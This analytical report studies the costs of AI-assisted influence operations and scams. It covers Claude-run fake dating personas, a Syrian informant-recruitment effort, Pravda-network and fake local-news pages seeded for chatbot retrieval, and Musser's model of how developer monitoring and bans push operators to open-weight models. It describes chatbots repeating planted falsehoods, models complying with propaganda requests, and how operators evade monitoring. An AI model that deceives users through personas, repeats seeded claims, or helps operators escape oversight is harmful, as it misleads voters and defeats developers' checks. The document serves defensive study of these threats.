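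The client's choice of measure matters only if recruitment is cheap. Suppose the operator in the first section's invented example can recruit people for 25 cents each instead of $2. The 4,000 chats then cost $3,000, or 75 cents each, and persuade the same 200 people at $15 per person, compared with $20 for the post. A client who wanted persuasion and knew these figures would choose the chats. But if the client pays a flat rate per person reached, the contractor will keep posting, because reaching someone costs one cent with a post and 75 cents with a chat. At the original $2, posts would cost less on both measures.

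Changing the contract would fix this if the client could trust the new count. Some deliverables are much easier to check than others:

| What the contractor delivers | Can the client check it? | How the contractor could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | Yes, by finding the article | Claim credit for somebody else's story |
| Views and likes | Partly, if the post is public | Use fake accounts |
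| Screenshots of comments | Yes, while the comments stay up | Post comments that nobody reads |
| Chat transcripts | Only with access to the accounts, and then not fully | Have a model play the voter |
| A survey with an unexposed comparison group | Yes, if the client hires the pollster | Pick a sample that is easy to persuade |

Faking a transcript saves the cost of finding a person to talk to, which is most of the cost of a chat, so a contractor paid per transcript would be strongly tempted to invent the voters. The operators of Sneer Review already wrote both the posts and the replies. A client could demand advertising invoices or slip its own testers into the audience, but it would have to monitor the contractor more closely than if it were buying newspaper articles, which it can count.

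This problem is smaller when the client and the operator are the same organisation. A political party that runs its own chatbot has no contractor to deceive it, and it can compare the opinions of people who chatted with those of people who didn't. If operators keep posting static content because of their clients' incentives, such organisations should adopt personalised conversation sooner than governments that hire contractors.

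### The odds of going viral

The cost of a view also depends heavily on luck, which the average does not show. Most posts reach hardly anyone, a few reach millions, and operators cannot reliably predict which ones will spread. A manager who has to report results every month might prefer 4,000 chats, which will probably produce similar results each time, to a batch of posts that usually fails.

Cheap text reduces this disadvantage because the operator can make more attempts. If one post in a thousand spreads widely, a team that writes 100 posts has about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, while a team that writes 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. This assumes that each post succeeds or fails independently and that the odds stay the same. If attention is scarce, the odds will worsen as other operators and ordinary marketers post more.

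Operators can also rely less on luck by using people who already have an audience. Storm-1516 uses influencers. The Iranian operators wrote to editors, and the articles that editors accepted spread much further than the comments. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI found that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed content in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The article is static, but getting it published may take a convincing exchange with one editor, and ChatGPT helped the Iranian operators draft the opening email.

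## The case for conversation with a few valuable targets only

The Iranian operators who wrote to editors wanted to influence thousands of readers but had to convince only the editors. One person in that position can justify hours of an operator's time. On this middle view, conversation is worth the effort when the target is an editor, an official or a possible informant, and posts remain the better way to reach everyone else.

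### When one person is worth a conversation

An operator should talk to someone if:

chance of success × value of success > cost of reaching the person + cost of talking

The figures below are invented. The value of success is the most the operator would pay for the result. The voter column continues the first section's example, in which posts persuaded people for $20 each, so the operator would not pay more than $20 to persuade a voter by chat. Reaching the voter costs $2 for recruitment and 45 cents for account upkeep.

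| Invented figures | Ordinary voter | Local journalist | Official with access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Value of success | $20 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected value (chance × value) | $1 | $100 | $5,000 |
| Cost of reaching the person | $2.45 | $50 | $500 |
| Cost of talking, with staff | $3 | $60 | $1,500 |
| Cost of talking, with a model | $0.05 | $1 | $20 |
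| Worth it with staff? | No | No | Yes |
| Worth it with a model? | No | Yes | Yes |

Officials were worth talking to before language models existed, and intelligence services have long employed people to do it. Internet Research Agency staff similarly wrote to activists who could organise rallies. But just reaching a voter costs more than the expected value of the conversation.

Only the journalist becomes worth talking to when a model replaces staff. The lower cost changes the decision when the expected value lies between the total cost with a model and the total cost with staff, which here are $51 and $110. If the middle view is right, operators can be expected to start talking to people who were previously not quite important enough to justify the cost, such as local reporters, town councillors and the administrators of large online groups.

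Using a model instead of a trained employee to talk to the official would save the operator $1,480. But if the model is a little clumsier and lowers the chance of success from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, the operator would lose $1,500 in expected value, which is more than the saving.

A failed approach can also be expensive, because a journalist who realises what is going on may write about it. The model's chat with the journalist is worth $49 more than it costs, so a 1% risk of an exposé that does $5,000 of damage would cancel the gain.

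### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

Fraudsters face the same choice. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why scammers who make up stories about stolen millions and corrupt officials don't also pick a less suspicious country. Of the emails on a website that collects scams, 51 percent named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34 percent named another West African country.

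He answers that the scammer wants most people to ignore the email. Sending it costs almost nothing, but each person who replies requires a long correspondence, and that time is wasted if the person becomes suspicious before paying. An absurd story discourages such people from replying. Those who still reply are few and unusually gullible, so the scammer spends his time on people who are likely to pay.

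Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, expresses this as a condition for attacking everyone. Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of corresponding with one person. Attacking everyone is profitable only if:

d > C ÷ (G + C)

This applies the rule for a single target to a crowd, with the cost of reaching people set at zero. If 1 percent of people would pay, the gain from each has to be at least 99 times the cost of an attempt. Herley suggests that perhaps one person in 10,000 or even fewer would fall for the Nigerian scam. At one in 10,000, the gain has to be about 10,000 times the cost. A scammer who cannot earn that much has to avoid most of the crowd.

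Herley supports the explanation with a model and a count of emails, but gives no data on what different emails earned. Scammers may instead be copying one another's templates. The argument about costs holds either way, since a scammer who answers every sceptic by hand will lose money.

### When replies cost almost nothing

Suppose a scammer can send a million people either a plausible email or an outlandish one, and everyone who falls for it pays $1,500. These figures are also invented.

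| Invented figures | Plausible email | Outlandish email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who eventually pay | 10 | 5 |
| Income | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| Profit if each correspondence takes $20 of staff time | −$5,000 | $6,500 |
| Profit if each correspondence takes 5 cents of inference | $14,950 | $7,497.50 |

When humans handle the replies, only the outlandish email is profitable, even though it brings in half as many victims as the plausible one. A language model can handle the 990 people who reply to the plausible email and never pay, at a total cost of less than $50, so the scammer no longer needs to deter them.

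A few months after ChatGPT's release, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argued in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that the labour of persuading people to send money limited scams more than the number of replies did. Scammers could therefore use a flexible chatbot to profit from the much larger group of people who would never believe an implausible story, such as a Nigerian king wanting to give them a billion dollars.

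The change can be partial. Herley also considers a scammer who ranks people by how promising they look and places a real prospect above a hopeless one 90 percent of the time. If 1 percent of people are real prospects and each yields nine times the cost of an attempt, the scammer does best by pursuing only 34 percent of the real prospects, because pursuing more would waste too much effort on hopeless cases. By the same formula, cutting the cost of an attempt to a tenth raises that share to about 80 percent.

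Propagandists need a different filter from scammers. The people who answer a crude partisan message mostly agree with it already. That suits an operator looking for someone to hold a sign at a rally, but an operator who wants to change minds has to talk to the kind of sceptics a Nigerian scam email drives away.

### Where scammers still use people

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance scams run from compounds in Southeast Asia, where crime syndicates force trafficked people to befriend strangers online. They interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers. In one division of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff had the job of finding victims and winning their trust by text, largely from scripts. Workers asked early on about a person's job, family and experience with investments, and the team dropped anyone who seemed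 too poor or too sceptical. Once a victim trusted the persona, senior staff took over and extracted the money.

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers copied text in and out of it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. The researchers heard of no syndicate that had fully automated the trust-building stage. Insiders said trafficked labour still cost less than paying for a model through its developer's programming interface. Forced workers earn very little, and weeks of daily messages use far more text than the five-cent chats described earlier. But model prices have fallen since those interviews, so the comparison may have changed.

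To test whether a model could build trust, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text two partners for a week. The volunteers believed that both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46 percent) agreed when the agent asked, and about four (18 percent) agreed when the human did.

The two partners recommended different apps, which could explain part of the gap, and the human partners had only six hours of training. The volunteers had promised to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the experiment is evidence that a model can keep up a friendship for a week, but not that it can start one with a stranger who has made no such promise.

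Insiders expected people to keep handling the final stage, where one mistake can waste weeks of work. If they are right, operations will still have to select a few targets for their skilled employees, but they can do so after a model has talked to everybody, based on those chats.

An influence operator could copy this arrangement, but only if strangers are cheap to reach. In the invented example, the official is worth $3,000 after the costs of reach and staff. If one stranger in 10,000 were such an official, screening strangers by chat at $2.50 each would cost $25,000 for every official found, much more than finding officials in a staff directory.

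### Fake dating apps

A business that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 shows conversation working on a large scale under better conditions. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised to Americans as fully human. Claude also played most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person, or nearly seven a day.

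Users saw roughly three AI profiles for each real one. The real profiles belonged to gig workers, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They did things Claude could not, such as appearing live on video, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine. Their typing was partly automated. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one.

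The studio's dating apps gave it exposure that an influence operator would have to pay for with each new conversation. People who install a dating app want strangers to write to them, and they come back to check for messages. The studio still had to persuade people to install the apps, and Anthropic does not report what that cost. But once someone had joined, the studio could introduce them to one persona after another without paying to reach them again.

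Users also paid for the conversations, buying in-app coins to refill a limited allowance for matching and messaging. Anthropic gives no revenue figures, but the inference was probably cheap. If each message required the model to process 2,000 tokens at the average March 2026 price of $1.15 per million, two weeks of conversation would have cost about $5,400, or 22 cents per user. A $5 coin purchase would cover that cost for 23 users, not counting the gig workers' wages and the cost of attracting people to the apps.

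### What fraud has that persuasion lacks

One successful scam can pay for many failed conversations. Losses to romance scams rose by 38 percent in 2025, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, and older Americans lost more than $500 million. Gressel and colleagues write that victims of the compounds often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. A $50,000 loss from one victim would cover the cost of recruiting more than 13,000 people at $3.63 each, the advertising cost per conversation in the experiment on Meta's platforms. A political operator who spent the same $50,000 and persuaded one of those people would get no money back.

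Even in crime, getting access to someone does not guarantee a profit. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that thieves can steal bank passwords by the million, but need hard-to-recruit accomplices to move the money before the bank reverses the transfer. The dating apps avoided this problem by selling coins inside the product. The problem is worse in political persuasion, because a voter who changes their mind still has to vote, and the operator gains only if enough others do the same.

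Payments also give fraudsters a reliable measure of success. The studio could compare two personas by how many coins their admirers bought. An operator who wants votes cannot see how people voted, and people may tell a chat partner whatever keeps the conversation friendly.

Political operators also lack the dating apps' easy supply of strangers who are willing to talk. Few people would install an app so that a stranger could change their political views. An operator could get around this by owning a dating app and slipping politics into conversations that users already pay for, though Anthropic's account of the studio mentions no political messages.

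Judging results and reaching people are both less of a problem when the targets are few and valuable. An informant brings in no fees, but the operator can read what the informant sends and judge whether it was worth the money. A particular person may also be easy to reach if the operator has a suitable disguise. For example, the people who impersonated an Iranian activist could write to contacts who already trusted him.

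### An attempt to recruit informants in Syria

The operation in Anthropic's report that best fits the middle view targeted Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. Some Uyghur fighters had recently joined the new Syrian army in units that the Chinese government considers terrorist. An operator who worked in Chinese and did not know Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria who might have access to those units and offer them money for information. Anthropic believes the operation was aligned with the Chinese government, but has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for state security.

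The operator first used other software to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude organised the material in Chinese and helped pick out people whose money troubles or family circumstances might make them receptive. It then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they arrived and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the operator's messages were convincing. It declined some requests, including one to create fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic does not say whether anyone agreed to become an informant.

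The operator automated the reading of many messages to hold a few conversations. This reduces both costs in the rule. Sorting the messages makes suitable people cheaper to find, and translation lets the operator talk to them without hiring a trustworthy Arabic speaker who is willing to help recruit spies. A human still directed the approach over several days. With so few targets, automating the typing would have saved little, and the language skills were probably worth much more.

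Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, sees a similar pattern in state surveillance more broadly. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, he said that AI was making this work cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. A government can still investigate many more of the people on its existing list of targets. One Chinese intelligence operation that monitors religious groups used to need many teams of analysts, but now a single office with an AI assistant produces thousands of investigations a month.

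## Static pages written for public chatbots to repeat

An operator who wants to chat with voters has to find them first, and in the earlier examples finding them cost more than chatting with them. But many people already take their questions to a chatbot. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users, according to The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026). If a public chatbot repeats claims from an operator's static web pages, those claims reach people in a conversation that a technology company pays for.

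### Live search and training data

A chatbot can pick up a page through live search. Before answering a question about current events, it often searches the web and passes text from the results to the model, which uses it to write the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A page that ranks well can affect answers within hours. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) calls abuse of this process "RAG poisoning". He counts more than 50 companies that help clients get their content into AI answers, so an operator can copy established commercial techniques.

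A page can also enter a model's training data. Developers train models on huge collections of pages copied from the web, so a claim that appears on enough of them may turn up in answers even when the chatbot doesn't search. But the operator has to wait for a new model, and the developer may discard the page before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for instance, describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of a model's training data.

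The evidence is better for live search. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested how drawing on state media changes models' answers to questions about territorial disputes. Retrieving one country's articles moved the answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. The researchers supplied the state media themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary searches find it.

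The best evidence on training data concerns governments that control much of the press in a language. Waight and colleagues (2026), cited by Li and colleagues, found that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the researchers also got more positive answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English.

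A covert network of websites can supply far less material, at least in English. In 2025 all state media, including public broadcasters such as the BBC, supplied 0.19 percent of the pages in the English training collection that Li and colleagues examined. The share was much higher in some languages with little web content, reaching 17.8 percent in Uyghur.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites aimed at 49 countries. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced their administration to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads the sites, and one of the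 English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025).

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, concludes that the network is trying to influence AI models rather than human readers. It quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The low readership fits that aim, but a contractor paid per article would also have a reason to publish millions of pages that few people read.

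In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it gave every chatbot a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request written to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around safeguards. About a third of the 450 responses repeated the claim, 48 percent refuted it and 18 percent did neither. When NewsGuard asked why Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media app, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, although the app had never been available in Ukraine. Only 56 responses linked to a Pravda article containing false claims.

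An academic study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found a much lower rate the following month. The researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok several times each in Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 responses, only 5 percent supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 8 percent of responses, but only four responses used such a link to support a false claim.

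Differences in method explain at least part of the gap. NewsGuard also tested smaller companies' chatbots, and it counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot repeated the claim with a warning. A third of its prompts posed as someone trying to generate misinformation, and it did not publish separate results for each kind of prompt, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. The Truth Social example does show that chatbots sometimes failed on milder questions too. NewsGuard also sells AI companies data for catching false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

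### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from prompts the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories. None came from the three prompts about famous claims that major news outlets had debunked. The researchers argue that successful manipulation would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts.

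But operators can create a void by inventing something that nobody else has reason to write about. In January 2025 Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike on Ukraine. No such instructor existed. Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025) reports that searches for the name had previously led only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant, and that several chatbots repeated the story as fact. The Storm-1516 stories about Zelenskyy's supposed yachts and villas work similarly, because a search for his name and a yacht's name mostly finds the smear.

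Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material in bulk instead of concentrating on obscure subjects. Bulk publishing is weak evidence against targeting when articles cost almost nothing, since an operator can publish everything and expect some of it to fill a void. The evidence therefore shows where the network's pages have a chance of working, but doesn't settle what its operators intend.

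It is also unclear how much the Pravda sites influence chatbots. When NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing the sites but still repeated the claims, using other Russian propaganda sites. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's coverage of AI and foreign influence, takes this as proof that blocking one network isn't enough. The audit also suggests that some chatbots would have found the same claims without the network.

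Publicity about a false claim can lead to fact-checks that fill a gap in reliable coverage. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the Truth Social claim and linked to fact-checkers. NPR reports that models' answers also improve greatly once fact-checks enter the training data, so training can work against the operator too.

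Newer tests still find failures. The think tank Demos tested five models on material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under sanctions. Miller, who led the research, reports that 16.6 percent of 3,000 responses fulfilled the operation's aim and another 30.9 percent discussed its claims without flagging the source. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots refuted the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time.

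NPR also found that the chatbots were less likely than the first page of search results to leave a false story completely unchallenged, while the AI summaries above those results were more likely to. An operator may therefore find it harder to mislead someone who asks a chatbot than someone who clicks through links. Google objected that such questions are rare and do not represent normal use.

### The Talarico video

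On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, Storm-1516 gave chatbots a false claim that almost no reliable source had covered. In a fake video, probably made with AI, a man who called himself a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, describes what followed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

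Nearly 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when NewsGuard asked about it. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also repeated the claim and cited pages that did not mention the matter. Fact-checkers were only beginning to respond. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), dated October 21, reports that the real man whose name the video used said he was not the person in it.

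The timing suggests that the chatbots relied on live search, since developers could hardly have trained a new model on the video overnight. It does not show that the operators were targeting chatbots, and Brandt thinks the operators may have benefited by accident.

The published evidence doesn't support her further claim that the chatbots helped the accusation reach a much broader audience than a social media post could, because nobody has reported how many people asked them about it. Most of those who did had probably already heard it. In the terms of the receive-accept model, the video gave people the message and the chatbots made some of them more likely to accept it, since a doubtful viewer who checks the story and gets a confident confirmation has less reason to doubt it.

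### Fake local news in 14 states

A network of websites discovered the same month looks much more deliberate. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reports research by VisionHeight, an Israeli threat intelligence firm, on sites with names such as "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". VisionHeight first counted 37 sites in six states, then 460 pages across 14 states. Each state usually had five or six sites, which cited one another. The firm does not say who was responsible.

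Earlier operators built fake local newspapers for people to read, but these pages are too repetitive to interest most people. They repeat statements such as "Candidate X is the stronger choice" hundreds of times, varying the issue from housing to taxes and so on. A voter who asks a chatbot which candidate is better on housing might get an answer based on a sentence written for that question. The pages cover contests including races for the House of Representatives, judgeships and local offices, where few other pages are likely to compare the candidates on each issue.

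The owners also set the sites to admit crawlers, the programs that major US AI companies use to collect web pages. Many news publishers block these crawlers, which affects what training data contains. Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets' share of the state media pages in their English collection rose from about 60 percent to 93 percent between 2024 and 2025, mostly because pages from independent broadcasters disappeared.

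There is little evidence that the sites worked. VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity, an AI search service, cited the "Tarheel State Report" as its first source for one answer. Johnson does not estimate how many voters saw such answers or changed their minds.

### What the operator pays for

In the cost formula, the technology company pays the inference cost of every conversation, and the operator needs no personas to hold those conversations. Generating 460 pages of 1,000 tokens each would cost about 31 cents at the earlier price of 68 cents per million tokens. Most of the operator's spending would go to web addresses, hosting, and finding out what chatbots cite.

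Exposure, however, depends on two things that the operator does not control directly:

people exposed = people who ask × share of answers that repeat the claim

In the invented examples below, the operator spends $5,000 on each subject, and a false answer has a persuasive effect of two percentage points.

| Invented figures | County judge's race | New rumour about a Senate candidate | Famous claim about a war |
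|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask | 500 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Answers that repeat the claim | 40% | 20% | 0.1% |
| People exposed | 200 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| People persuaded | 4 | 200 | 20 |
| Cost per persuaded person | $1,250 | $25 | $250 |

In the first section's example, a post cost $20 per person persuaded and a chat run by a model cost $50. The rumour's cost per person falls between the two. The other two subjects cost far more because subjects that many people ask about seldom have voids. Journalists usually write about those subjects, which closes the void. A new rumour is the main exception, but it may last only a day.

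An operator can get around this by covering many small subjects. If the same $5,000 paid for pages on 100 county races, the pages would persuade 400 people at $12.50 per person. That may be why the 14-state network consisted of repetitive pages about so many contests.

### Whether operators still need chatbots of their own

An operator who wants many people to believe a simple claim has much less reason to build its own chatbot if it can seed pages for public chatbots to repeat. It doesn't need advertisements to reach an audience, and it has no fake accounts for platforms to delete. As with any private chat, outsiders rarely see what the public chatbot tells people.

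The method would also suit contractors, who could impress a client with a screenshot of Gemini repeating a claim, even if hardly anyone else had received the same answer. Alyukov and colleagues found that Gemini's responses to the same prompt differed on average 17 percent of the time in whether they supported the false claim. A contractor could therefore keep asking until it got the answer it wanted.

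But the operator cannot steer a public chatbot's conversations. A chatbot run by the operator could answer every objection with another argument for the claim, whereas a public one may drop the claim when the user pushes back. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. Developers can also correct an answer for all users at once. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions its search summaries had got wrong, the company's search engine stopped producing summaries for them.

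The operator also cannot choose who asks the public chatbot questions. Seeded pages give the operator no way to befriend a particular official, follow up on what a voter said last week or ask an activist to organise a rally. They are an alternative to chatbots built for mass persuasion, but they do little to help an operator recruit an informant.

The two methods could also work together. If an operator's chatbot persona mentions a scandal and the target asks Gemini whether it is true, Gemini might confirm it from a page the operator planted. An operator with its own chatbot would then have more reason to publish static pages, because they would make the chatbot more persuasive.

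## What language models save on writing, and what monitoring adds back

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) calculated how much a language model saves on writing for a hypothetical operator who needs a large number of short posts. The operator can pay people either to write the posts or to check a model's drafts. The calculation leaves out fake accounts and distribution, which may cost more than the writing. Musser also co-wrote the 2023 forecast with Goldstein and colleagues.

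### Writing a post or checking a draft

A post written by hand costs *w*/*L*, where *w* is the writer's hourly wage and *L* is the number of posts the writer finishes in an hour. Musser took both figures from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. Wages ran from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. Internet Research Agency staff had to tweet five or six times an hour, while Cyber Front Z, a group that appears to be linked to the agency, expected 20 to 25 comments. These ranges put the cost of a post between 6 cents and $1.91. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of wage and output, which gave an average of 44 cents.

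Three more quantities matter when a model writes the drafts. A person can request and check drafts *α* times as fast as they could write posts. Each draft has an inference cost, *IC*. And only a share *p* of the drafts is usable, sometimes after a light edit. The operator pays for the rejected drafts too, so the formula divides by *p*:

cost per usable post = (w/(αL) + IC) ÷ p

The model saves money when this is less than *w*/*L*. Multiplying both sides by *p* and dividing by *w*/*L* gives the break-even condition:

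p > 1/α + IC × L/w

The last term is the cost of a draft as a fraction of the cost of writing a post by hand, and it is usually small. Without it, the condition is *p* > 1/*α*. If checking is five times as fast as writing, more than one draft in five has to be usable.

Musser let *α* vary from 2 to 10. The average of 1/*α* over that range is 20 percent, and inference at 2023 prices adds about four percentage points. This explains the paper's best-known result, that a model saves money once roughly 25 percent of its drafts are usable. That threshold could be anywhere from 12 to 51 percent, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from *α*. The evidence for *α* comes from programmers rather than propagandists. In one study, programmers accepted a quarter of an AI tool's suggestions and got 6 percent more done, which implies that they handled suggestions about 4.3 times as fast as they wrote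 code.

If 75 percent of drafts are usable, the average cost of a post falls from 44 cents to about 13 cents, most of which is the checker's wages. Across 10 million posts, the operator saves about $3 million, though the plausible range is $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimates the largest likely saving at about 70 percent of writing costs. Few operators would save the full $3 million, because few post that much. In the data Twitter released on state-linked accounts between 2018 and 2021, only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had posted more than 10 million tweets.

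Cheaper writing may save a campaign little if writing is a small part of its budget. In the first section's invented example, production took $200 of the post's $10,000 budget, so cutting production costs by 70 percent would lower the cost per persuaded person by 1.4 percent.

### The cost of getting caught

A company that runs its own model can watch what customers ask for and ban those who misuse it. Musser adds two quantities for this. The chance that any one draft leads to a ban is *λ*, and *P* is what the ban costs the operator, which Musser assumes is half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. The cost per usable post becomes:

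(w/(αL) + IC + Pλ) ÷ p

If fewer than one draft in 1,000 leads to a ban, monitoring hardly affects the operator's choice. As the rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the operator's costs mount. To push an operator with a 75 percent reliable model back to human writers, the developer would have to catch about one draft in 25. Few developers could do that without banning many innocent customers.

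That calculation assumes the operator has no other model to use. Nobody watches an open-weight model once an operator has downloaded it, so an operator will switch to one as soon as the bans cost more than the commercial model's better drafts save. With *p₁* for the commercial model and *p₂* for the open-weight one, that happens when:

Pλ > (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂) ÷ p₂

Suppose the open-weight model is 90 percent as reliable as the commercial one. One ban per 500 drafts is then enough to make the operator switch, and monitoring adds less than $250,000 to a campaign of 10 million posts, however good it gets. (Musser also gives a figure of $740,000 for a smaller gap, 75 percent against 70. The formula yields only about $96,000 for that case at average values, so the lower estimate looks safer.)

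### What access to a better model is worth

Musser also compared renting a model, adapting an open-weight one and training a new one from scratch. The prices are from 2023.

| Choice | Up-front cost | Usable drafts | Cheapest for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model, one ban per 1,000 drafts | None | 85% | Up to about 130,000 posts |
| Open-weight model with extra training | $600 | 85% | About 130,000 to 410 million posts |
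| Model trained from scratch | $4.6 million | 100% | More than about 410 million posts |

The lower threshold could be between 38,000 and 420,000 posts, and the upper one between 82 million and 1.1 billion. Even a government would struggle to reach the upper one. Musser cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, but many separate officials write them, and no single official would recover the cost of training a model.

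An operator who wants static posts should spend very little on access to better models. Over 10 million posts, a model whose every draft is usable saves about $180,000 more in checking time than one whose drafts are usable 85 percent of the time. That is about 4 percent of the cost of writing the posts by hand.

Operators don't always choose the cheapest option. Musser recalls that analysts in the 2010s expected a wave of Russian deepfakes, but these stayed rare until the tools became easy to use. In a companion article, CSET's *How much money could large language models save propagandists*, Musser predicts that some small campaigns will use commercial models even though they know the developer monitors them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep finding influence operators among their customers, which fits that prediction.

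### Ten million posts at 2026 prices

Inference is now so cheap that it barely affects the formula. A draft that uses 500 tokens of input and output costs about three hundredths of a cent at the September 2026 average price of 68 cents per million tokens. That lowers the break-even point from about 25 percent to 20 percent.

Reliability is harder to update, because nobody has published current figures for how many drafts a propagandist would accept. The closest substitute is in *InfoOps Bench*, for which Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. The table sets *p* to the share of responses that, as judged by a second model, kept the claim at full strength or made it worse. It keeps Musser's averages for wages and checking speed.

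| Who writes | Usable drafts | Cost per usable post | 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | – | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | $0.99 | $9.9 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | $0.20 | $2.0 million |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 78% | $0.11 | $1.1 million |
| Ministral 14B (open-weight) | 91% | $0.10 | $1.0 million |

In 2023 Musser could assume that the best commercial models would also be the most useful to a propagandist. For claims like these, one of the two open-weight models in the table is now more useful than either commercial model. An operator would choose it even if no developer monitored use, so monitoring adds nothing to the operator's costs.

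The benchmark measures how often models comply, but it is a poor guide to the quality of their responses. Ministral 14B added invented details to the original claim in 62 percent of its responses, so an operator who needs a consistent story would have to edit many of them. The Haiku row probably overstates the cost, since a checker can spot a refusal in a second. Quelle and colleagues also selected unusually harmful claims. When they used harmless political statements instead, Haiku complied 70 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 95 percent. Much of what influence operations post, such as the IRA's advice to vote for Jill Stein, is closer to these harmless statements.

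Because inference is nearly free, the checkers' wages are the only large cost left in the formula. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes how a campaign can avoid that cost too, by sending AI-written messages to real supporters who post them from their own accounts. These supporters check the messages as unpaid volunteers.

### DC Weekly before and after

The best field evidence comes from DC Weekly, a website that switched to a language model partway through its operation. The site was part of a Russian operation and posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. It helped spread a false story about Zelenskyy's yachts, which tens of thousands of social media users repeated, including members of Congress. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected the site's articles before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analysed the 22,889 published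 from April to November of that year.

Until September 20, 2023, the site copied stories from other outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT, and changed little except the name of the source. From that date, the operators used a language model to rewrite the stories. They revealed this by publishing some of the model's notes to them, including one that mentioned OpenAI's GPT-3 and another explaining that the article favoured Republicans and Trump. Other leaked notes contained importance scores for stories, so the model probably also helped choose what to publish.

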